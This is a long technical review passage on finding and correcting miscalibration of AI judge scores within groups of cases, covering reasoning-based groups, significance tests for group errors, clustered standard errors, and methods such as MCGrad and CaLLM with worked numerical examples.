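They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks. In a separate call, they asked it whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the score. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty about the answer, whether it treats at least two answers as plausible and gives reasons for each, and whether it checks a key step by a second method. Each question defines a group of responses, and the groups overlap. Gemma saw neither the correct answer nor the score, so a response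 can be assigned to its groups before anyone knows whether it is right.

The following results come from responses to MMLU questions about computer security, all with scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Fedorova and colleagues had already multicalibrated the scores by topic. The paper gives the size of the second group, and the size of the first follows from the accuracies.

| Reasoning | Responses | Mean score | Accuracy | Mean residual |
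|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed several answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% | −0.26 |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% | +0.14 |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% | −0.01 |

An evaluator checking this topic at this score level would conclude that the scores were fine. The difference between the two groups is hard to explain by chance, even with so few responses, although Fedorova and colleagues chose this bin from many possible ones as an illustration.

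The same kind of error appeared in other topics. In each of six MMLU topics, responses with initial scores above 0.9 were recalibrated in the ordinary way, ignoring groups. The recalibrated scores were too high where the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low where it didn't. This may explain why correcting the scores by reasoning alone also gave better calibration within topics than ordinary recalibration did.

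Fedorova and colleagues then ran the patching algorithm with different lists of groups. These are the Brier scores on new questions:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

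Calibration within topics stayed about as good as before. On the first three benchmarks, using the reasoning groups alone worked almost as well as using both kinds together. On PopQA, where the model got only 21% of the answers right, topics mattered more.

Adding more groups doesn't guarantee better scores. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can help only if they offer a larger correction than the existing groups at some step of the algorithm, or still contain errors at the end. Even then, they can make the scores worse. In one small example from the paper, adding a group that contains every case leads the algorithm to give three different cases the same score. The final mean squared error against the true probabilities is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

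### Does the reasoning have to be faithful?

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but the method can still use the text as a feature, like length or topic. The scores only need to be wrong in a consistent direction when the text has a certain property. For example, if a model sounded unusually confident when it was uncertain, a question that detected this tone would define a useful group.

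Fedorova and colleagues add that the corrected scores are never used to train the model, so the procedure does not train it to write differently. The link between text and errors could still change for other reasons, such as a new version of the model, which would make the corrections out of date.

The quality of the labels matters more. When the smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, adding reasoning groups still lowered the Brier score on all four benchmarks, but by less. On MMLU-Pro, the score fell from 0.163 to 0.155 with Qwen3-4B and to 0.139 with Gemma. A version without a labelling model used the length of the reasoning and counts of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". It reached 0.148 on MMLU-Pro and takes little compute, so it is a practical first attempt.

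Reasoning groups also transferred better to new kinds of question. In all twelve pairings of one benchmark for fitting with a different one for testing, corrections using both reasoning and topic groups beat corrections using topics alone. But even with reasoning groups, corrections fitted on PopQA made the scores on MMLU worse than no correction (a Brier score of 0.269 with both kinds of group, compared with 0.233). The model got 83% of the MMLU answers right, a base rate very different from PopQA's.

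The benefit was smaller in the test closest to an AI judge. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether a response to a user was safe, and human labels served as the outcome. Adding the ten questions lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions written for the task, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102 but increased the calibration error in the worst-calibrated topic. It therefore seems that someone has to think of the right questions for each task.

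### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | How it describes a group | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SliceLine (Sagadeeva and Boehm) | recorded features | a rule | groups with wrong scores but ordinary error |
| Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | embeddings and true labels | a phrase | wrong probabilities that leave the predicted class unchanged |
| Signed search (Zhang and Neill) | recorded features | a rule | errors unrelated to those features |
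| Residual tree | recorded features, including the score | a short rule | patterns that no single split reveals |
| Learned local errors (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar) | hidden states and many outcomes | none | weak or rapidly changing errors |
| Reasoning questions (Fedorova and colleagues) | written reasoning and a model to label it | the answer to a question | anything nobody asked about |

The datasets in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's study had between 12,000 and 193,000 cases, and most evaluators can't collect nearly that many human votes for a judge. With a few hundred votes, a shallow tree on a handful of features is more realistic. A reward model or a judge that returns only a number gives no reasoning to label, and a model offered only through an API may not come with access to its hidden states. An evaluator could use embeddings from another model, but the study didn't test this.

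The two recent methods also haven't been compared with each other. Both studies used a version of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, but one took the base model's immediate answers and the other let the model reason first, so their results don't show which method finds more.

An evaluator could use local averaging to find a region where the scores are too high, then read a sample of its cases or fit a small tree to describe them. A description such as "long essay prompts" is easier to check than a region in a network's internal space, because someone can apply it to new cases and see whether the error persists. Zhang and Neill ran this kind of check on several datasets by holding out half the cases. The errors in the groups they found kept the same direction in the held-out half but were smaller.

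## Telling real group errors from noise

Even a perfectly calibrated judge will have a nonzero mean residual in almost every group, because each vote is partly random. An evaluator needs to know how large a mean residual chance alone could produce.

### How many cases a group needs

Suppose a judge gives every comparison in a group a score of 0.7, and that score is right. Each outcome then has a variance of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, so the mean residual of $n$ independent cases has a standard error of

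$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{0.21/n}.$$

With 100 cases, the standard error is 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. If the scores differ, the average of $s(1-s)$ replaces 0.21. The usual 5% test flags a group when its mean residual is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, here 9 points.

To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, a real error must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it. An error of size $d$ therefore has to equal $(1.96+0.84)$ standard errors, which gives

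$$n = 0.21\left(\frac{2.80}{d}\right)^2 .$$

Reliably detecting a 5-point error takes about 660 cases, and detecting an error half that size takes four times as many. With only 100 cases, the test would detect a 5-point error about 19% of the time. In categories of 25 questions, like those in Karkar and Chopra's forecasting study, it would reliably detect only errors of about 26 points or more.

### Checking 200 groups at once

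If an evaluator tests 200 groups at the 5% level and the scores are right in all of them, about $200\times0.05=10$ will still look wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group then has to pass at the 0.025% level, which moves the threshold from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. The chance of even one false alarm is now at most 5%, whether or not the groups overlap. The number of cases needed in each group rises to

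$$0.21\left(\frac{3.66+0.84}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}700 .$$

Testing 200 times as many groups therefore takes only about 2.6 times as many cases per group.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method tests the smallest p-value at $0.05/200$, the next at $0.05/199$ and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It flags the $k$ groups with the smallest p-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/200$. If 20 groups have p-values below 0.005, it flags at least those 20, and about 1,100 cases per group would be enough to detect a 5-point error at that level. Benjamini–Hochberg seems sensible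 for choosing which groups to examine further, because one false lead in twenty does little harm there.

The number of tests used in any of these corrections has to include every group that someone checked. An evaluator who checks 200 groups and reports only the five most interesting should still correct for 200 tests.

### Why the largest error shrinks on new data

Among 200 well-calibrated groups of 100 cases each, the largest gap will average almost 14 points. Tested on its own, a gap that size would have a p-value of about 0.003 and look like a serious error. The largest of many noisy gaps is biased upwards because chance probably helped make it the largest.

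The same selection exaggerates real errors. With 100 cases, only gaps above 9 points pass the 5% test, so a real 5-point error that passes will appear to be about 11.5 points on average. This probably explains some of the shrinkage that Zhang and Neill saw when they checked their groups on held-out cases.

Searching for groups makes the problem worse, because a regression tree compares a huge number of possible groups, which are hard to count for a Bonferroni correction. The solution is to write down the definition of the group the search found, then compute its mean residual on cases the search did not use. This tests only one group, so the 660-case figure applies again and the estimate is no longer inflated.

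Repeating the whole search on the new cases would not serve the same purpose, because it would produce another inflated maximum. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, point out that the worst group in one batch need not be the worst in another. They also show that if a model's predictions don't depend on which cases it was trained on, the largest group error will on average be the same in training and validation data, however many groups there are. Similar maxima in the two batches are therefore some evidence against overfitting, but they don't show that any group error is real.

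### Calibration error in small groups

A common summary is worst-group ECE, the largest expected calibration error in any group. It has a second upward bias, because ECE averages absolute gaps, so positive and negative noise can't cancel. If perfectly calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and sorted into ten bins, a group of 100 has ten cases per bin and an average ECE of about 0.10, compared with about 0.01 for a group of 10,000. Worst-group ECE therefore tends to pick out a small group even when all the scores are perfectly calibrated.

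Kumar and colleagues showed that this bias can differ between models and so distort comparisons between them. They proposed subtracting an estimate of the bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the version of this correction for absolute gaps. One simulates a new outcome rate for each bin, centred on the observed rate $\bar y_b$ with variance $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)/n_b$, and recomputes the ECE. The average increase in ECE over many simulations is the estimated bias. The corrected value can be slightly negative. According to the review, testing with uncorrected ECE rejects well-calibrated models too often.

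Subtracting the bias does not remove the scatter, so the highest ECE across many small groups is still mostly noise. A more general check is to simulate outcomes from the scores, recompute worst-group ECE each time, and see how often the simulated value exceeds the observed one. This accounts for the number, sizes and overlaps of the groups.

### Adding up residuals in order of score

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins altogether. They sort the cases in a group by score and keep a running total of the residuals, divided by the number of cases in the group:

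$$C_j=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\le j}(y_i-s_i),\qquad D_g=\max_j C_j-\min_j C_j ,$$

where the total starts at $C_0=0$. It climbs where the scores are too low and falls where they are too high. The range $D_g$ is the largest total error over any stretch of scores.

The earlier example of scores that were multiaccurate but not multicalibrated shows how this works. A judge scored 500 code comparisons, half at 0.3 and half at 0.7, and people preferred the first answer 50% of the time at both scores. For the 500 essays, the rates were 10% and 90%. Ignoring noise and treating tied scores as one step, the running totals are:

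| Group | After the 0.3 scores | After the 0.7 scores | Range $D_g$ | Noise $\sigma_g$ | $D_g/\sigma_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0205 | 4.9 |
| Essays | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0205 | 4.9 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0145 | 0 |

Both groups end at zero, which is why their mean residuals reveal nothing, but the range records how far the total moved on the way. The noise level is the standard deviation of the final total when the scores are right,

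$$\sigma_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}s_i(1-s_i)} .$$

When scores are well calibrated, the range averages at most about $1.6\,\sigma_g$. Guy and colleagues calculate their overall measure by multiplying the largest $D_g/\sigma_g$ by the noise level for all cases together. Here it is $4.9\times0.0145\approx0.07$.

They tested it on a model predicting which Californian households have a tablet computer, using up to 1,000 groups generated from the households' features. Before recalibration, the worst group was the whole population, with a range of 0.057. Isotonic regression cut the whole-population range to 0.0037, below the 0.0045 that perfectly calibrated scores would give on average. The group measure was still 0.017, about six times the noise level, so some group errors remained even though the overall figure had fallen to the level expected from noise.

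Without the division by $\sigma_g$, the largest range in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after recalibration. These ranges came from groups so small that even well-calibrated scores would have produced a range of about 0.2 by chance.

Dividing each group's error by its noise makes groups of different sizes comparable, but the largest ratio still tends to grow with the number of groups checked. If the scores were right in 1,000 independent groups, the largest ratio would typically be about 3.8, not 1.6. For a smaller model of Orange County alone, the largest ratio after recalibration was 4.5. The group with that ratio was defined by language, sex, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about telephones, and two sets of sampling weights. This odd combination suggests that chance played a part.

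The running total can also miss errors that change sign from one score level to the next. These errors cancel, so the total stays near zero even though every score may be badly wrong.

### How far the scores would have to move

Another way to measure miscalibration is by how much the scores would have to change to become calibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues compare several such measures in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. The simplest, worst-group distance, takes the smallest average change that would calibrate each group, multiplies it by the group's share of all cases, and reports the largest result.

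The choice of measure can determine which group an evaluator looks at first. In an invented example, three groups are drawn from 10,000 comparisons, all scored 0.7. Because each group has only one score, its ECE and cumulative range both equal the absolute difference between 0.7 and the group's observed outcome rate.

| Group | Cases | Outcome rate | Gap | Gap ÷ noise | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
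| Code | 5,000 | 67% | 0.03 | 4.6 | 0.0150 |
| Translation | 500 | 60% | 0.10 | 4.9 | 0.0050 |
| Poems | 20 | 45% | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.0005 |

Worst-group ECE ranks poems first, although a few out of 200 well-calibrated groups of that size would show a gap that large by chance. Guy and colleagues' measure ranks translation first. It orders groups by the strength of the evidence for an error, so in a large enough sample even a trivial error can rank first. The worst-group distance ranks code first because the error there affects the most cases, but it gives small groups almost no weight. A group with 1% of the cases and scores wrong by 50 points would still rank below code.

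For masked miscalibration, it seems best to use the noise-scaled measure to discard gaps that chance could explain, then rank the remaining groups by the size of their gaps on new data.

Scores can also be far from the true probabilities when the worst-group distance is small. Derhake and colleagues give an example with three equally common cases, all scored 0.5, whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. One group contains the first two cases and the other the last two. Both groups have an outcome rate of 0.5, so the scores are perfectly multicalibrated, although each is wrong by 0.3.

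If the third probability is 0.81 instead, the second group's rate becomes 0.505, and calibrating that group alone would move its scores by only 0.005. But the middle case belongs to both groups and can't have a score of 0.5 in one and 0.505 in the other. The only scores that calibrate both groups are now the true probabilities, which differ from the current scores by 0.303 on average, so the distance to full multicalibration jumps from 0 to 0.303. It would jump almost as far if the third probability were 0.800001. A large enough sample could distinguish 0.800001 from 0.8, but the difference could always be smaller, so no number of cases fixed in advance guarantees a reliable estimate of this distance.

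Derhake and colleagues fix this by also requiring calibration in every overlap of the groups. The middle case then has to be calibrated on its own, and the distance is about 0.3 in both versions of the example. However, $k$ overlapping groups can divide the cases into as many as $2^k-1$ parts, about a million for 20 groups. Derhake and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of labels an audit needs grows exponentially with the number of groups. The audit is practical with a handful of groups and enough cases in each overlap.

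The proof uses a judge that scores every pair at 0.5. People might be evenly split on every pair, or they might all agree on each pair but prefer the first answer in half of the pairs. With only one vote per pair, the data look the same in both cases. Several votes on the same pair would help distinguish the two cases.

### Testing for a bad group without naming it

An evaluator with a few thousand cases may not be able to say which group has wrong scores, but may still be able to show that one exists. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, designed a test for this. The hypothesis it tries to reject is that every score is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the true probability. The version for scores that are too low works as follows:

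1. Split the cases in two. On the first part, train several models to predict the residual from the features and the score.
2. Sort the second part by predicted residual, largest first.
3. Go down the list, adding up each case's actual residual minus $\delta$, multiplied by its predicted residual. The test statistic is the highest point that the total reaches under any of the models.
4. Simulate new outcomes with probability $s+\delta$, the highest that the hypothesis allows, and recompute the statistic many times. Reject the hypothesis if the real value exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

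If one of the models has found a group whose scores are too low, that group's cases come near the top of the list, and the total climbs steeply, then levels off or falls. The test works without specifying the group's size in advance because it uses the peak wherever it occurs. An early peak suggests a small group.

A two-sided version sorts the cases by the absolute size of the predicted residual. For example, a model might correctly predict residuals of +0.2 for code and −0.2 for essays on 250 held-out comparisons from the original example, where every score is 0.7. With $\delta=0$, the plain residuals add up to about zero because the code and essay errors cancel. Multiplying each residual by its prediction makes both groups' products positive on average, so the products add up to about $250\times0.2\times0.2=10$, roughly seven times their noise.

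In simulations, Feng and colleagues' test detected bad groups more often than the alternatives. One kind of alternative sorts cases into bins by predicted residual, which can split the bad group. Tests that add up residuals without binning, as this one does, had up to twice the power of binned tests. Another alternative averages over every case with a positive predicted residual, which dilutes the bad group. The new test had its largest advantage over that method in small samples. Trying extra residual models reduces power only slightly, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of their number, but the choice of models can matter a lot. Random forests were good at finding the errors of a logistic regression but poor at finding those of another random forest, where a different type of model did better.

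Feng and colleagues also audited two real models with a tolerance of 5 points, using between 2,000 and 8,000 cases. A hospital readmission model gave scores that were too high, apparently for a small group of patients. A toxic comment classifier gave scores that were too low for a wide range of comments. Evidence of errors in the opposite direction was only moderate for both models, so neither is a clear example of masking. After the score itself, the most useful feature for finding the classifier's errors was whether a comment mentioned black identities.

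Splitting the data once gives an exact limit on the rate of false alarms, but uses only part of the data for testing. A cross-validated version tests every case, using models trained on other cases. Its limit on false alarms is guaranteed only in large samples, though in simulations it kept them to the intended rate with as few as 100 cases. If either version fails to reject, the residual models may just have been poor or the sample too small.

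### Later tests

*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) applied the test to models that detect skin cancer. It gave the residual models the network's internal representation of each image and the patient's recorded details, which suggests a way to use the test on AI judges. *FairTree* (2026) builds the significance test into a tree. At each split it checks, for example by shuffling cases between the two sides, whether the mean or variance of the residuals differs between them by more than chance would allow. Its residuals are prediction minus outcome, so the signs need flipping.

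The most direct evidence on masking comes from *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026). Its audit learns groups on one part of the data and tests them on another. In simulations where local errors offset each other, comparing overall figures flagged a problem in at most 0.7% of runs. The group audit did far better but located the bad regions only roughly, with an $F_1$ of 0.45 to 0.62, where 1 would mean flagging exactly the right cases.

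When errors were about 5 points, the audit beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. It lost the other three to a method that groups cases by their predicted residuals. In two of those three, the region with errors depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, so groups learned from the outcome were likely to miss it.

An auditor who repeatedly checks an ordinary p-value and stops when it falls below 5% will eventually get a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), also from Feng's group, treats the audit as a series of bets instead. Suppose the claim is that a system is at least 83% accurate in every sizeable group, and the auditor suspects 60% in one of them. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by $0.40/0.17$ for every wrong answer and by $0.60/0.83$ for every right one. If the claim is true,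 the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the auditor chooses each case in light of earlier results and stops at will. If accuracy in the group really is 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 cases.

This method tests for low accuracy, so it would miss a group whose scores are too low but whose answers are mostly right. The same kind of bet should work on residuals, since their expected value is zero when the scores are calibrated, but the paper doesn't include that test.

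### Cases that share an outcome

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 successive forecasts of 0.7 on each of five elections, and the predicted candidate wins three of them. Over the 100 forecasts, the outcome rate is 60% and the mean residual is −0.10, which looks significant at 2.2 standard errors from zero by the first formula in this section. But there were only five elections, and if each predicted candidate had a 70% chance, three or fewer would win 47% of the time.

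A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the residuals within each event before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(e_i-\bar e)\Big)^2}.$$

Each election won contributes $20\times(0.3+0.1)=8$ and each one lost contributes $20\times(-0.7+0.1)=-12$. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{3\times64+2\times144}/100\approx0.22$, almost five times the earlier figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for benchmark questions and describes it as a sliding scale. At one end, the cases in a cluster always agree, and the cluster counts as one case. At the other, they are unrelated, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. One can also resample whole clusters at random, as *evalci* does, and see how much the mean varies.

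For planning, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a formula from survey sampling. With an average of $m$ cases per cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between their residuals, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of

$$1+\rho\,(m-1).$$

If a judge scores ten answers to each prompt and $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 3.7. Detecting a 5-point error in one group then takes about 2,440 answers from 244 prompts, instead of 660 answers. Scoring more answers to the same prompts helps much less than adding prompts. The same applies to Le's market data, where many trades share each contract.

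Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives 50 clusters as a common minimum and puts the false-alarm rate of a 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also reports failures in small evaluations with clustered questions and describes a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

Dependence between answers can also mislead a search for group errors. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test whether similar cases have similar residuals by multiplying the residuals of pairs of answers, giving more weight to pairs with similar features. If the scores are right, the products should average zero. But two answers to the same prompt often succeed or fail together, so their product tends to be positive even when the scores are right, and including such pairs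 can make the test reject calibrated scores. Dey and colleagues therefore use only pairs from different prompts. In a controlled example where two groups' errors cancelled at every score level, their test detected the errors and a test based on the scores alone didn't. On calibrated scores, its false-alarm rate in most settings was between 4.9% and 5.9%, close to the intended 5%.

The same care is needed when splitting data into one part to search for group errors and another to test them. All answers to one prompt, or all forecasts on one event, have to go in the same part. Otherwise the search can pick up an error that exists only because a particular election surprised everyone, and the test forecasts on the same election will seem to confirm it.

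## Correcting the scores group by group

Once an evaluator has confirmed a group error on new data, they can correct it. The patching algorithm does this for a list of groups, but someone has to write the list. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Meta often struggled to write one. The paper's algorithm, also called MCGrad, finds the groups itself using only the features of each case.

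### Trees that can see the score

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. It starts from the existing scores and repeats the following round:

1. Give the trees the features of each case and its current score $s$. Fit them to the outcomes, starting from the log-odds of the current score, $F$.
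2. Add the trees' total output, $h(x,s)$, to the log-odds and multiply the sum by a constant, so that $F_{\text{new}} = \theta\,(F + h(x,s))$.
3. Convert the result back to a score and use it in the next round.

Because the score is one of the inputs, a tree can pick out a group within a range of scores, such as code comparisons scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

As explained earlier, fitting a logistic regression makes the residuals multiplied by each feature sum to zero. Boosting works towards the same condition for every tree $h$ that it could build:

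$$\mathbb{E}[\,h(x,s_{\text{old}})\,(y-s_{\text{new}})\,] = 0 .$$

This is nearly multicalibration, except that the trees group cases by their old scores while the residuals come from the new ones. A correction can therefore leave errors at the new score levels, so MCGrad runs another round. Once a round no longer changes the scores, they are multicalibrated for every group the trees can represent.

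In the original example, a judge scores 500 code and 500 essay comparisons at 0.7, but the outcome rates are 0.9 for code and 0.5 for essays. The first tree splits the cases by subject. Each leaf's full step, in log-odds, is its mean residual divided by its average $s(1-s)$, or $0.2/0.21$ for code. MCGrad's default settings take only 2.9% of that step, so the scores move to about 0.706 for code and 0.694 for essays. After the round's 94 trees, they are about 0.887 and 0.513. Multiplying the log-odds by the constant $\theta$, about 1.06 here, then brings the code score to 0.90. This barely changes the essay score, because its log-odds are close to zero, so the next round has to finish correcting it.

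### Protection against noise

To avoid fitting noise, MCGrad holds back part of the data and measures log loss (the average negative log-likelihood) on it. It counts the rounds completed before this loss rises, then runs that many rounds on all the data. If the first round raises the loss, MCGrad leaves the original scores unchanged.

By default, MCGrad also limits each tree to five leaves and requires at least 160 cases in each leaf. The values of $s(1-s)$ in a leaf must also add up to at least 20, which takes about 2,000 cases when the scores are near 0.01. Without these minimums, a leaf could isolate a few dozen low-scoring cases that all happened to have an outcome of 0 and push their scores towards zero.

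These defaults suit large datasets. With fewer than 320 labelled cases, they don't allow even one split.

### Public data and production models

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets on topics such as income, credit and medical visits, each with 11,000 to 3.2 million cases. The original scores came from logistic regression. MCGrad reduced Guy and colleagues' noise-scaled group error by an average of 56% over a large set of automatically generated groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10% and the patching algorithm by 1%.

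The patching algorithm had received only a short list of groups, so a second comparison measured the error on exactly that list. MCGrad reduced this error by 54% and patching by 36%, although MCGrad had received only the features that define the groups. A third method, a single boosted model that also received the list, reduced it by 51%. MCGrad ran for up to 35 rounds. When it was limited to one, the group error more than doubled on six datasets.

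Log loss also fell by about 10% on average. Some of that drop is probably because boosted trees often predict more accurately than logistic regression. Tax and colleagues ran a fairer test on 27 of Meta's production models, which were already boosted trees with Platt scaling. They compared each one, on live traffic, with a version that used MCGrad instead. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of them.

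Tax and colleagues added MCGrad to 120 models on a second platform and compared the results with the originals. Log loss improved for 88.7% of the models and expected calibration error (ECE) for 86%, with a median fall in ECE of 54%. In a later sample of 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%. Some models got worse, and ECE rose by 26% or more for about a tenth of the later sample. They inspected some of the models that got worse and mostly found errors in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test cases from different populations.

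Hundreds of models at Meta now use MCGrad, together producing over a million corrected scores per second. That shows the method is practical at scale, but none of the production figures measure errors within groups. The original models on the second platform had not been recalibrated, so ordinary Platt scaling might have achieved part of the improvement in ECE.

### Applying the method to an AI judge

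An AI judge reads text, so there is no table of features to give to the trees. CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, creates one from embeddings. It needs a set of comparisons with human votes, an embedding of every answer, and the judge's score for the first answer in each comparison. The judge scores each pair only once. CaLLM subtracts the second answer's embedding from the first's, keeps the 4 to 32 directions in which these differences vary most, and gives them to MCGrad along with the score.

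The subtraction emphasises differences between the answers, such as length or style, and suppresses what they share. This makes it suitable for correcting biases towards one kind of answer. But it probably also removes much of the information about the subject, so CaLLM might work poorly on the code and essay example unless someone added the subject as a feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained their map of local errors to separate cases with different residuals, whereas CaLLM uses embeddings without further training.

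### What the embeddings must reveal

The paper proves a limit on the error that can remain in a group $g$ whose members nobody has identified. For the cases with scores in a band $B$,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-s \mid g, B\,]\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\tau + P(B)\,(\lambda\varphi + \chi\psi)}{P(g,B)} .$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\alpha\tau$ is the error that approximate multicalibration tolerates, where $\tau$ is a noise scale.
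- $\lambda$ is the typical size of the part of the judge's error that the representation (the embeddings and the score) doesn't reveal.
- $\varphi$ is the same quantity for group membership.
- $\chi$ is the error that the representation does reveal but the trees haven't corrected, including some slack for the tolerance.
- $\psi$ measures how poorly the trees approximate the part of group membership that the representation reveals.

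Each product is small if either of its factors is small, so CaLLM can correct the scores for a group it can't identify, as long as the representation reveals the errors themselves. Dividing by $P(g,B)$ makes the limit weaker for rare groups.

An example proves that the term $\lambda\varphi$ can't be removed. Suppose half the comparisons are about code and half about essays. People prefer the first answer in 70% of the code comparisons and 30% of the essay comparisons, and the judge scores every comparison at 0.5. If the embedding is also the same for every comparison, any correction has to give them all the same score. The best single score is 0.5, which the judge already gives.

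In this example, every score is wrong by 0.2, so $\lambda=0.2$. Membership in the code group is 1 or 0, which is always 0.5 away from its average, so $\varphi=0.5$. The other terms are zero, and the limit is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.5}=0.2 ,$$

exactly the error that remains. The paper gives a version of this example for groups of any size.

The developer can solve this problem by adding a column that is 1 for code and 0 for essays. Then $\varphi$ and $\psi$ both become zero, and only the tolerated error $\alpha\tau/P(g,B)$ is left. In the example, the trees can split on the new column and move the scores to 0.7 and 0.3. It therefore makes sense to add a column for every group that someone already suspects of being miscalibrated and rely on the embeddings for the rest.

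### When better scores change the verdict

Correcting a score affects accuracy only if the score crosses one half. Let $C$ be the cases where the verdict changes and $s'$ the corrected score. The paper proves that

$$\text{accuracy gain} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2s'-1|\;\mathbf{1}_{C}\,\big] \;-\; 2\alpha(\tau_1+\tau_2) .$$

The first term adds up how far the new scores are from 0.5 in the cases that changed. The second accounts for the errors that approximate multicalibration permits, with $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ as noise scales for changes in each direction. Accuracy is certain to rise when the first term is larger than the second. The corrected scores must also be calibrated separately for cases where the original judge chose the first answer and those where it chose the second.

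Suppose a judge scores everything at 0.7, and people prefer the first answer in 90% of code comparisons but only 40% of essay comparisons. Correcting the essay scores to 0.4 reverses the judge's verdict on the essays, which are half the cases. Accuracy on the essays rises by $|2\times0.4-1|=0.2$, so overall accuracy rises by 10 points, from 65% to 75%. In the original example, where the essay rate is 50%, the correction lowers the Brier score but can't raise accuracy.

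### Results on five sets of comparisons

The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The researchers kept all comparisons with the same prompt together when they split the data for fitting and testing. They measured the largest error among groups based on position, length and model family.

CaLLM reduced these errors by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best results among four rival methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. However, the rivals target particular biases and, unlike CaLLM, don't learn from human votes. The researchers also compared CaLLM with ordinary Platt scaling, which uses the votes. The table shows the remaining group error, in percent, on the three largest datasets.

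| Dataset | Groups | Raw judge | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM with named groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, 73,900 pairs | position | 12.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| | length | 22.5 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Arena, 53,800 pairs | position | 16.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| | length | 16.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| | family | 16.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| PPE, 10,200 pairs | position | 15.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
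| | length | 16.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| | family | 15.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Platt scaling removed most of the position and family errors without using any information about the answers, apparently because the raw judge's scores were poor overall. On Arena, the raw judge's error was 16.11% for position groups, for family groups and for a separate set of 1,000 automatically generated groups. Errors for such different groups would be unlikely to match to two decimal places unless the same cases determined all three. The measure probably counts all cases together as one group.

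For length, by contrast, Platt scaling removed 17% to 41% of the error, compared with 53% to 75% for CaLLM, and naming the groups roughly halved the remaining error. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that correcting by group achieves something ordinary recalibration can't.

The fall from 22.5 to 5.6 isn't direct evidence of masked miscalibration, though, because the measure, Guy and colleagues' range of running totals, is never negative. The scores could have been too high for one group and too low for another, or too high for both by different amounts. The paper doesn't report each group's mean residual, which would distinguish the two cases.

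Accuracy rose by about 4.6 points on average, with the largest gain on RewardBench, from 86% to 93%. Platt scaling gained only about 1.4 points. The rest of the gain probably comes from the trees, which can learn what kinds of answer people prefer from the embeddings and votes. If so, the corrected score combines the judge's score with the prediction of a small preference model. This helps predict votes, but it also makes the score depend more on who voted.

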